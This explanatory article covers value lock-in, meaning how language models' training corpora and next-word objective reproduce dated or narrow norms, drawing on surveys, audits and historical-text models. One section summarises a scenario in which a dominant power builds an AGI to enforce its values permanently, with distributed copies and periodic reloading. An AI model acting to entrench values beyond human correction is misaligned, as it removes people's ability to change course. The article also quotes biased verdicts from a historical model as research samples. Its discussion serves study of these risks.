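# Value Lock-in from AI Training on Unrepresentative Data and Unsupervised Objectives

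## What value lock-in means and how a language model is trained

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of norms stays dominant because AI systems keep reproducing it, so change becomes slow, difficult or impossible. A norm here is a group's shared view of what is acceptable, required or wrong. The concern is mainly about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, which reflects the norms its writers held when they wrote it.

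*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a survey mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, illustrates the problem with a short exchange. Someone asks a model what a family is, and the model answers that it is "a man and a woman who get married and have children". Weidinger and colleagues invented the exchange, like all the survey's sample dialogues, so it isn't evidence about any particular model, but it shows the kind of value that lock-in would freeze. The answer leaves out same-sex couples, single parents, unmarried parents and couples without children. Because it reads like a dictionary definition rather than a moral opinion, a reader can easily miss the norm it contains.

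Norms of this kind change, and language changes with them. Weidinger and colleagues point out that English speakers once referred to a doctor or lawyer as "he" by default and now also use "she" or "they", and that "queer", long a slur, became a word people use for themselves. A model trained before such a shift would continue to produce the older usage. They propose continually updating the model with "broader and future data", unless its purpose is to represent one community at one time. Broader data is needed because a corpus written today by a single community would still omit other communities' ideas of a family. Even a perfect cross-section of humanity in 2021 would become outdated as views change, so the model also needs newer data.

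### Where the term comes from

In the ethics of technology, the idea of lock-in grew out of an older idea that built things fix values in place. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, wrote of technology's potential to "lock-in" values and illustrated it with Langdon Winner's 1980 article "Do Artifacts Have Politics?". According to Winner, Robert Moses gave New York low bridges that limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to more affluent public spaces. Such bridges continue to limit access long after anyone would defend the policy. Gabriel and Ghazavi note that people in machine learning usually discuss this worry as algorithmic bias.

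Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, used "value-lock" to mean that technology built on language models "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings". They were thinking of social movements, which deliberately change language. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and returned to articles about earlier shootings. A model trained before those revisions has only the earlier framing. Bender and colleagues add that a movement the press ignores may leave hardly any text for even a later model to learn from. Weidinger and colleagues, among them Gabriel, drew on both papers later that year and used the full phrase "value lock-in".

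Philosophers concerned with the very long-term future were already using the phrase "value lock-in" for something far more drastic. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) described a "Value Lock-In view", on which a future technology will let the people alive at the time make their values last indefinitely. He associated the view with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who think this technology will be AI more capable than humans. MacAskill presented the view as one possible reason to think that the present is the most important time in history, a conclusion he considered unlikely.

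William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought the idea to a wide audience. It compares history to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but can barely alter once it has set. MacAskill describes ancient China's Hundred Schools of Thought as a period when change was still easy, and says it had become difficult by the Song dynasty. He considers artificial intelligence the key technology for lock-in today because writing gave ideas influence over thousands of years, and AI might extend that to millions.

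Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worked out the argument at length in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. MacAskill calls their definition the best he knows in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for a research group of that name. Global value lock-in happens at some moment if two conditions hold:

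- Before that moment, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values.
- After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it.

Under this definition, a society could be locked in and still change within the smaller set. MacAskill concedes that there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and the ordinary way early events constrain later ones, because how much the range must shrink is a matter of degree. Qiu and colleagues have since given lock-in a mathematical definition, tied to feedback between a model and its users.

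More recent technical work again applies the term to present-day problems. *ProgressGym* (2024), which introduces methods for teaching models about moral change, defines value lock-in as the entrenchment of biased values and beliefs across a society, and treats it as a pressing concern with existing systems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses the term for an AI system keeping one person "unnaturally" attached to particular preferences while they interact. Depending on the context, the phrase may therefore refer to a chatbot's outdated definitions, one user's habits, or the last moral change in history.

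### Three claims of different strength

It helps to split the argument into a weak, a middle and a strong claim, because each relies on a different kind of evidence.

The weak claim is that a trained model keeps norms that are dated or that only some groups hold. This claim is about the model itself, and researchers can test it by asking the model questions. Some of the early evidence is indirect. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Lazaridou and colleagues, which found that language models did worse on text from a later period than their training data. Making the models larger did not by itself fix this, but further training on newer text helped. The study shows that what a model learns about language is tied to the period of its training data. However, it measured prediction in general, and a model could fall behind on names and news without falling behind on morals.

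The middle claim is that widespread use of such models slows moral change in society. This requires more than a model containing dated norms, since an old encyclopaedia contains them too and is not usually thought to hold society back. People must absorb norms from the model, or find it harder to spread new ones because of it, and the effect must be large enough to matter beside schools, families, courts and other influences on opinion. Weidinger and colleagues described a possible feedback loop in which a model repeats certain norms, its users adopt them in their own writing, and that writing becomes training text for the next model. They presented this as something one can "envisage", which fairly described its status in 2021. They classed exclusionary norms in language technology as an observed risk, citing for example software that could match a name only to "he" or "she", but wrote only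 that lock-in "may" impede social change.

In criticizing MacAskill, the political philosopher Eric Schliesser raises a doubt that bears on this middle claim. Schliesser (2022) observes in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* that writing greatly increased the number of ideas in circulation. He argues that technology has no built-in tendency to make values uniform, and that whether a society stays plural depends heavily on its institutions, which he thinks MacAskill neglects. He also complains that MacAskill offers no measure of how malleable present society is, and at times describes the age as homogeneous. This complaint also applies to language models, because if moral views were already converging for other reasons, a fall in their variety after chatbots arrived would not show that chatbots caused it.

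The strong claim is that change becomes irreversible, or nearly so. Here the case is a thought experiment with definite steps. Suppose one state or coalition dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants its constitution to last. MacAskill, summarising Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes what it could do:

1. Build an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution.
2. Give that AGI the power to do so, for instance through control of police and military machines.
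3. Store copies of it in many places, so that no accident destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the working versions have not drifted from their goals.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review published on the same day as the book, the economist Robin Hanson grants that software can last forever but denies that this makes its values stable. He argues that firms, cities and nations are also roughly immortal, yet their values change a great deal, and that software gets rewritten and decays. A lasting lock-in would need a power that keeps its own values fixed and also takes over the world. Hanson thinks such a takeover would require a sudden leap in AI ability, which he doubts will happen. Schliesser objects that the scenario in *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that most of the great powers agree to set up the enforcing institution, which comes close to assuming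 world peace.

MacAskill's 2025 essay partly answers these objections. A single country could lock in its own values without a world government, and two rivals could bind themselves by a treaty that AGI enforces. Hanson's examples also lack the reloading step, since no firm can consult an unaltered copy of its founder. But an exact copy on a disk guarantees only that the file stays the same. The argument also requires someone to keep giving it power, which remains speculative.

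Evidence for the weak claim supports the strong one less than their shared name suggests. In the AGI scenario, somebody chooses and enforces the values, which could be up to date at the time, whereas nobody chooses the family answer. The two cases overlap at one point in Forethought's essay, where MacAskill borrows Max Planck's idea that science advances as older generations die and newcomers with better views replace them. He suggests that moral progress may work in a similar way. If so, people who can design the minds that come after them might entrench current norms by building them into those minds. A developer who trains a new language model already does a modest version of this.

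### From a store of text to an assistant

Training begins with the corpus, the body of text from which the model learns. Bender and colleagues put the corpus for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 570 gigabytes, including a filtered copy of much of the public web. Developers determine whose writing is included when they choose what to collect and discard. The model's training cutoff is the date after which no text was added to the corpus.

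Pretraining is the next and largest stage. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. A vast number of these adjustments produces a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text but has not been trained to be helpful.

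Weidinger and colleagues trace this method to speech recognition in the 1970s, when Frederick Jelinek's group used the probability of a string of words to help work out what a speaker had said. For that purpose, an engineer wants a faithful copy of how people talk, regardless of whether they ought to talk that way.

Researchers call next-word prediction an unsupervised objective because it doesn't require people to label the training text. In supervised learning, as Gabriel and Ghazavi explain, a model learns from labelled data, such as scans that a doctor has marked as healthy or diseased. In unsupervised learning, it looks for patterns in data without labels. Many researchers now prefer the term "self-supervised" for language models, which is more exact because each prediction has a right answer, the next token, supplied by the text itself. Under either name, training scores the model on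 how well it predicts the words of a sentence, whether the sentence comes from a 1950s marriage manual or a recent essay on divorce, and nobody has marked the norms in either as sound.

Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. The model still learns by predicting one token after another, but from text that somebody has selected to show how an assistant should behave.

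Preference optimisation changes the objective itself. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. People's judgements enter training directly at this stage, so it may offer a chance to correct outdated norms. *ProgressGym* argues that RLHF is not enough, because raters have the biases and moral blind spots of their own time, and a model trained to please them adopts those too.

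The developer then deploys the model, and its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. A user can ask for the view of another country or century, and the answer will change for that conversation. This does not change the default answer set during training, which is the one the model gives when the prompt names no country, group, year or viewpoint.

In the last stage, a newer model replaces the old one. Bender and colleagues doubted in 2021 that even large corporations could afford to retrain their models fully and often enough to keep up with changing language. That doubt is now outdated, since the leading developers release new models several times a year. But a new model may still have the old norms, because its corpus may include text written by earlier models and by people who had been using them.

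The data determine which norms are available to a model, and the objective determines how those norms become its behaviour. If nearly every passage about families in a corpus describes a married couple with children, the model has little else to draw on under any objective. If six passages in ten describe such couples and the other four describe other households, a suitable prompt can bring out any of them, yet the model's default answer may still mention only the married couple. Weidinger and colleagues particularly suspect the common practice of having the model always output its most probable next word, which can make the majority view in the corpus the only answer anyone sees. Adding text about other households is the obvious place to start for the model with the one-sided corpus, but it might do little for the second model, which already has plenty.

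## Whose writing the training data contain

Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that the size of a web corpus does not guarantee that it includes every kind of household, faith and opinion, even though anyone with a connection can publish on the web. They described how people are left out at every stage of producing and collecting the text. Some people never go online, some leave the large sites, some write where crawlers seldom look, and some use words that a filter rejects.

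### From the internet to the corpus

Internet use stood at 98% in Northern Europe and 29% in Africa, according to figures from 2020–21 cited in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026). People who are online also contribute unequally to the sites that developers draw on. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls. These figures are out of date, but much of what people wrote in those years is still online for developers to collect.

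Some people join a large site but later leave or lose their accounts. Bender and colleagues cite Jones, who documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up. As targets of harassment leave or are suspended, the remaining users write a larger share of the site's text, and the site becomes less welcoming to people like those who are gone.

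A crawler finds new pages by following links from pages it already has, so it easily misses writing that few people link to. Some older adults in the US and UK prefer blogs to social media for sensitive subjects, and on these blogs they discuss in detail what counts as age discrimination. Because the blogs have few incoming links, a corpus may lack the arguments against ageism that older people have made.

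Filters then remove some of the pages the crawler collected. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier, a program that sorts documents, on Wikipedia, a collection of books and pages linked from Reddit. It then kept the pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, that most resembled those texts. Reddit users' choice of links thereby influenced a corpus much larger than the pages they had linked to. Nobody measured what the classifier removed besides gibberish.

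The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, used a blunter filter that discarded any page with even one of about 400 banned words. Most of the words concern sex. One is "twink", a gay slang word for a slim young man, so the filter drops pages by and for LGBTQ people along with pornography. The list also has a handful of racial slurs and white-supremacist terms, so the filter removes some hateful pages too. The list alone isn't enough to determine which way the filter tilts the remaining text.

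C4 is heavy on Wikipedia, patents and American news, according to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Over 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English. Later open corpora have more languages, but in very unequal amounts. *TokEval* (2026), a study of the software that splits text into tokens, used 30 languages from FineWeb2, a large multilingual collection of web text. Russian accounts for 32.9% of their bytes. In a training mix that the researchers made to imitate the imbalance of real corpora, English web pages supply 36.9% of the bytes and Tamil, a language with more than 70 million speakers, supplies 0.1%. Tamil's share is even smaller when counted in letters, because a Tamil letter takes up three bytes and an English letter takes up one.

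Developers can change these proportions. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a corpus of about 27 trillion tokens with a deliberately large German share, and its developers list every source and its size. Developers more commonly publish only a total. OpenAI has disclosed little about its training data since GPT-3, so outsiders cannot count whose writing went into the models behind ChatGPT.

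### How old the text is

A new norm is underrepresented in training data because people have had fewer years to write about it. Suppose people write about marriage at a steady rate for twenty years, and every writer switches to a new norm at the start of the eighteenth year. Only 15% of the passages in the resulting corpus will express the new norm. If the volume of writing grows by 20% a year, the share rises to 43%, still a minority even though no writer holds the old view any more.

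The web's growth does help, then, because web corpora are fairly recent. Most documents in C4 date from after 2011. Copyright has the opposite effect, because freely usable text is often old enough for its copyright to have lapsed. *Common Corpus* (2025), a collection intended for training without legal or ethical problems, includes 199 billion tokens of public-domain American newspapers and 111 billion of French ones. Its public-domain subsets list 27.2 billion tokens of Latin books, more than the 23.4 billion of Spanish books and newspapers combined. A developer who relied on such sources to avoid lawsuits would also take in more of the norms of past centuries.

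Social movements make text harder to date, because they change how people write about past events. As Black Lives Matter grew, Wikipedia's editors revisited earlier police shootings and linked separate incidents into one story. A corpus collected after those edits will still contain the original news reports, most of which stay online unrevised.

Wikipedia's volunteers recorded this movement unusually well. Bender and colleagues cite research showing that news outlets tend to ignore peaceful protest and focus on dramatic or violent events, so their coverage is nearly always critical. If a movement has no such volunteers, a model may learn about it mainly from unsympathetic reports.

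Users can learn little about the age of a model's training text from its stated cutoff, since a crawl made in 2025 also collects pages unchanged since 2010. Researchers therefore try to estimate an effective cutoff from the model itself. Cheng and colleagues did this in 2024 by measuring how well a model predicts successive monthly versions of Wikipedia articles.

When documents have no reliable dates, a training corpus can differ enormously from the one intended. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes an attempt to train a Classical Chinese model on nothing written after 1840. Liu's software dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, so it mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus was mostly text from before 1644, with twentieth-century material scattered through it. Liu re-dated the books and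 trained a new model, but its coverage still began to thin out around 1820. The court chronicles that supplied most of the late material stop there, because officials did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. People often write the record of a period well after it ends, so coverage of the last years before any cutoff will tend to be thin.

Modern models may show a similar lag in opinions. *ChronoCulture* (2026) found that when no year was specified, every model's answers were closer to an earlier survey than to the newest one on more than half the questions. For one model, though, picking a survey year at random would have given nearly the same result.

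### Whose opinions the models match

Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial corpus, so researchers often try to infer whose writing it contains from the model's answers. They give the model questions from an opinion survey and check which respondents it most resembles.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and 60 groups within it, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans. For each question, it compared the probability a model gave to each option with people's answers. The agreement score runs from 0 to 1 and takes account of the order of the options, so a model that says "a fair amount" where people say "a great deal" loses less than one that says "not at all". Most models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with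 each other on climate change. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Every model matched poorly with people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method across countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, putting 2,556 questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey to one of Anthropic's models. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, and they stayed closer to American than to Russian opinion even when the questions were in Russian. The model's answers could still be far from American opinion. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of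 Russians chose it.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023, later extended to newer models) placed five GPT models on a map of 107 countries and territories. The map has two dimensions, based on ten survey questions. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality. GPT-4o was next to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they varied on the traditional-to-secular dimension, with GPT-4 near the world average.

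Those models are now old, but audits of newer ones have found similar results. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible mismatch), the models' default English answers differed from those of people in the countries studied by between 0.31 and 0.37. Asking in the respondents' own language brought Gemini's answers 0.012 closer and moved the other three models' answers slightly further away.

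National averages hide differences within countries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) examined these differences with the European Social Survey, comparing ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 people in 30 countries on 47 questions. A person's score on a question is calculated by dividing the gap between the person's answer and the model's by the number of options, then subtracting the result from 1. If there are five options and the person picks 2 while the model picks 4, the score is 0.6.

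Models better matched people who were educated, financially comfortable, interested in politics or not religious. Muslims scored 0.035 below average, the lowest of any social group. Countries differed more than social groups did, with Sweden scoring 0.09 above Bulgaria, a little under half a step on a five-point question. Wightman and colleagues then reweighted each country's sample so that all countries had a similar mix of education, income and other traits. The differences between countries hardly changed, so Sweden's close match doesn't simply come from having many educated people.

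A high overall score can be misleading, however. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at about 0.75, but it also tended to choose answers in the middle of the scale, which can't be very far from anyone's. All these studies also rely on multiple-choice answers, and a model may express different norms when it drafts a letter or gives advice.

### How much comes from the corpus

These results don't fit easily with Bender and colleagues' prediction that white-supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views would be more common in English training text than in the population, and that models would amplify them. The assistants in the audits are closest to educated, secular and fairly liberal people. The audits do support another of their predictions, that wealthy countries would dominate. If the resulting norms became fixed, much of the world would be held to another society's current norms rather than its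 own outdated ones. Jordanians, for example, would be held to a default answer that suits present-day Finland.

One explanation is that Bender and colleagues were writing about base models, whereas most later audits tested assistants. In 2021 Johnson and colleagues had early access to GPT-3, before OpenAI had done much post-training, and asked it to summarise texts from several cultures. It turned a feminist critique by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice that assumed fixed differences between the sexes, Australia's gun laws into a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a call for immigration control. These summaries are close to what Bender and colleagues feared, but a few chosen texts are too few to show how often such changes happened.

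In the survey by Santurkar and colleagues, the base models best matched moderate, lower-income, Protestant and Catholic Americans, while OpenAI's tuned models best matched liberal, wealthy and well-educated ones. The table gives the scores for one base model and one tuned model from OpenAI.

| Group of Americans | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
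| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model matched each of these groups less well than the base model did. Liberals ended up with the best match because their score fell least. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the best-matched groups resemble the raters OpenAI had described for an earlier model, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost none over 65. But post-training need not have this effect, since AI21's tuned model still matched the same groups as the base models.

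Tao and colleagues also suspected that human feedback influenced the models' answers, because GPT-3.5 gave much more secular answers than GPT-3. This comparison is weaker than it looks because their "GPT-3" was text-davinci-002, which Santurkar and colleagues count among the tuned models.

Other evidence points to the corpus. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions their model matched. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined the public training data of three families of open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The researchers sampled about a million English documents from the pretraining corpora and had two language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5% were political,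 and there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In OLMo's post-training data, the ratio was about 6.3 for supervised fine-tuning and 4.5 for preference optimisation. The labelling models missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

Many of the left-leaning documents concern gender equality and the rights of racial and LGBTQ minorities. More of this writing apparently gets through the selection process than Bender and colleagues feared, although it's unclear whether members of those minorities wrote it. Filtering also seems to affect the political leaning of the data less than they suggested. The lightly filtered corpora and the more carefully curated ones leaned the same way on the policy issues Ceron and colleagues examined, and differed mainly in how strongly.

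Ceron and colleagues then compared each corpus's stance on eight policy issues with that of the model trained on it. The correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. OLMo's base model already reached about 0.91, and supervised fine-tuning raised this only to 0.96. However, each correlation was calculated from only eight data points. The pretraining corpora also correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own.

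The finding that base models best match moderates is shaky, and it is hard to reconcile with these results. Base models follow survey instructions poorly and often give weak, inconsistent answers. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly over the options will match the most divided group best, whatever that group believes. The most likely explanation is that the corpus already has a Western and mildly liberal lean, and that post-training, at least as OpenAI practised it, strengthens that lean. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern inside 14 open models, where distinctions between moral concerns such as care and authority form during pretraining and later training alters some of them.

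It is harder to show that a group's share of the data determines how well a model matches that group. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared GPT's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The match grew weaker the further a nation's culture was from that of the US (a correlation of −0.70). It grew stronger with the share of people online (0.69), as one would expect if models match the people who write the web. But it correlated more strongly with income per head (0.85), and rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides internet use.

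Within Europe, Wightman and colleagues found that models matched both the heaviest internet users and the people who spend the least time online better than average, though the second group can't have written much of the corpus. Language is also an unreliable guide to whose views models reflect. If text in each language carried its speakers' culture into the model, languages from related cultures should produce similar answers. But *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared models' political lean across 16 languages and found that the resulting groups had almost no relation to a standard map of civilisations. The typical agreement was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

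A direct test requires changing the corpus and retraining the model. Liu did this on a small scale with three models of the same design that differed only in how far their historical sources extended. Liu measured, as a ratio, how much worse each model predicted accounts of events after 1840 than accounts of earlier events, relative to a modern model. Adding later court records to the corpus cut that ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the improvement began with events of the 1820s, the decade in which the added records start. The added records clearly caused the better fit, but the test covered only court chronicles. Testing whether training data have a similar effect on norms would mean training otherwise identical models with more or less of one group's writing, then giving them that group's survey questions.

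## How next-word prediction turns past text into a default norm

If the mix of writers and years in a corpus shapes a model's norms, the training objective is the likely reason. A model scores best at next-word prediction when it matches the proportions in its training text, so a view common for decades can outweigh one that became common recently.

### What the loss rewards

Pretraining lowers a number called the cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens, written x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss is

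L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, based on the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token adds 0 to the sum if p is 1, 0.69 if p is 0.5, and 4.6 if p is 0.01.

Now suppose that many passages in the corpus ask whether some practice is acceptable, and that a fraction q of the writers answer yes. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p, its average loss on the answer is

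L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p, which is zero only when p equals q. With more than two answers, the average loss is also lowest when the model's probabilities match the writers' frequencies. That loss is the entropy of the writers' answers, which depends only on the data, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the writers' frequencies and the model's probabilities and is zero only when they are identical. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in the data. The formula does not account for whether an answer is right or when somebody wrote it, and neither do unsupervised objectives that reward agreement among a model's own judgements.

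Real models only approximate this minimum. Few questions appear word for word in a corpus often enough to have a meaningful frequency, so a model has to generalise from similar passages.

Models also learn norms from text that isn't about morals. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes a test based on 250 passages from books published in 1905–1914, on topics that people now understand differently. Some passages are factually outdated, such as an encyclopedia entry on beri-beri, a disease that writers then often blamed on a fungus. Others express attitudes that differ from today's, such as descriptions of places outside Europe, which tended to include generalisations about race. Giving such a generalisation a low probability raises a model's loss wherever one appears, so learning to predict a travel book includes learning its author's prejudices.

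*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) gave early evidence that pretrained models encode moral judgements. The researchers studied BERT, a Google model trained to fill in hidden words. BERT turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and they found the direction along which these lists varied most for questions such as "Should I lie?" An action's position along that direction correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students, and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. "Killing time" scored 0.4 and "killing people" −1.0, so the score didn't depend on the verb alone.

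Nobody had trained BERT to judge actions. But the result depended on which verbs the researchers used to find the direction, and the correlation was moderate at best with randomly chosen verbs. BERT also scored "eating meat" at −0.6, the same as stealing, compared with 0.8 from the online participants' answers.

### A worked example with three periods

Take an invented practice that most people once condemned and most now accept. Half the text about it predates 2010, and 20% of those passages approve. Another 30% of the text dates from 2010 to 2019, and 50% of it approves. The remaining 20% is newer, and 80% of it approves. If a question gives no clue about the year, a model that matches the corpus will approve with probability

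0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.41

A model that gave 0.41 would have an average loss of 0.68 on the answer. A model that gave the current figure of 0.8 would have a loss of 1.04, so further training on this corpus would push it back towards 0.41. That figure is an average across the three periods, weighted by how much people wrote in each, and doesn't match opinion in any of them.

Users see a further distortion, because the model produces only probabilities and software must turn them into text. This step is called decoding. The usual method is to draw each token at random according to its probability, after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature. The model computes a score z for each possible token, and at temperature T the probability of token i is

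pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures raise the probability of likely tokens at the expense of unlikely ones, which makes the output more predictable. With two possible answers, a temperature of 0.5 amounts to squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1:

0.41² / (0.41² + 0.59²) = 0.33

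As the temperature approaches zero, the software always outputs the most likely answer, which here is "no", although 80% of recent writers say yes. Weidinger and colleagues were worried about this decoding practice.

Under that rule, a model's norms can change suddenly. Suppose developers keep adding text with 80% approval to a corpus that started at 41%, and retrain the model each time. Overall approval reaches one half when the added text amounts to 30% of the original corpus, since (0.41 + 0.3 × 0.8)/1.3 = 0.5. The default answer is always no before that point and always yes after it, so users would see no change for years and then a complete reversal between two versions.

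The example treats yes and no as single tokens, but real answers seldom are. If nearly all approving writers say "fine" while disapproving writers split between "wrong", "immoral" and "unacceptable", "fine" may be the most likely first word even though most writers disapprove. Low-temperature decoding favours the most common wording, which is usually, but not always, the majority's.

### What a prompt can recover

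A good reply to this argument is that the same objective also preserves minority and recent views. If a model gave "yes" a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite the first time a writer said yes. The model also lowers its loss by learning who says what. In the example, average loss falls from 0.68 to 0.56 if the model can infer from other clues when a passage was written and predicts each period's answers separately. Naming a year in the prompt should then lead the model to give that year's view.

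| Period named in the prompt | Approval at temperature 1 | Approval at temperature 0.5 | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.33 | No |
| Before 2010 | 0.20 | 0.06 | No |
| 2010 to 2019 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 2020 or later | 0.80 | 0.94 | Yes |

Pretraining alone sets a default without erasing the alternatives. Even an undated question may contain clues, such as a recent slang word, that make newer passages a better guide to the answer. A real model's default could therefore be closer to current opinion than 0.41 is.

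Spelling is easy to count, so it can be used to test how training frequencies and the prompt each affect a model's output. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three small models on about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. Printers then spelled words like "commission" with either a *y* (*komisya*) or a *j* (*komisja*), and the spelling rules of 1918 made the *j* standard. The *j* spelling made up 33% of cases in corpus text kept out of training. With a neutral prompt, the two larger models used it in 31% and 27% of cases, close to the frequency matching expected from the training loss. When the prompt included four sample passages in the older *y* spelling, the figures fell to 2% and 3%.

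Kocur also tried to make two modern Polish models use the older spelling. Both used the modern spelling at least 95% of the time, and a heading that described the text as an excerpt from a 1905 newspaper, in the spelling of the day, changed that rate by less than one percentage point. Four sample passages reduced it to 45% in one model and 77% in the other. Both were base models, so an assistant model might respond better to a named year. Still, the result shows that a model can retain an alternative that the obvious prompt doesn't elicit.

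The reply also holds only if users know to specify a date. Someone who asks whether a practice is acceptable and gets a plain "no" has little reason to ask again and specify one.

### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have tested the effect of old text directly by training models on nothing else. Talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters, was the largest such model when it appeared in April 2026. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe its corpus as 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They warn that the model reflects the values of those texts and can offend.

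In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared the moral verdicts of talkie, a historical language model, with those of GPT-5.5. They rewrote 12 old survey questions as unfinished sentences, for example about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. For each sentence, they drew 25 completions at temperature 1 and identified the most common verdict. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. In talkie's chosen completions, spanking a misbehaving child was "justifiable", and marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". According to the paper, talkie had no instruction tuning, which would make these verdicts a product of pretraining.

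Ten out of twelve probably overstates the general difference between the models. The researchers deliberately picked contested subjects, and took a third of the items from questions on which American opinion had moved furthest. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 draws, until they restricted it to two options. Talkie's verdicts on euthanasia and spanking were split, which a single answer to each question would have hidden.

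It is less clear that talkie's verdicts match what people thought in 1930. No opinion polls on these subjects predate its cutoff, so Yakura and colleagues used the oldest available, from the mid-1930s to the 1960s. Talkie's verdicts matched the majority view on five of the eight questions they could check, and random guessing would do at least that well more than a third of the time. This fits the argument that a model reproduces its corpus, since published writers before 1931 were not a cross-section of the public.

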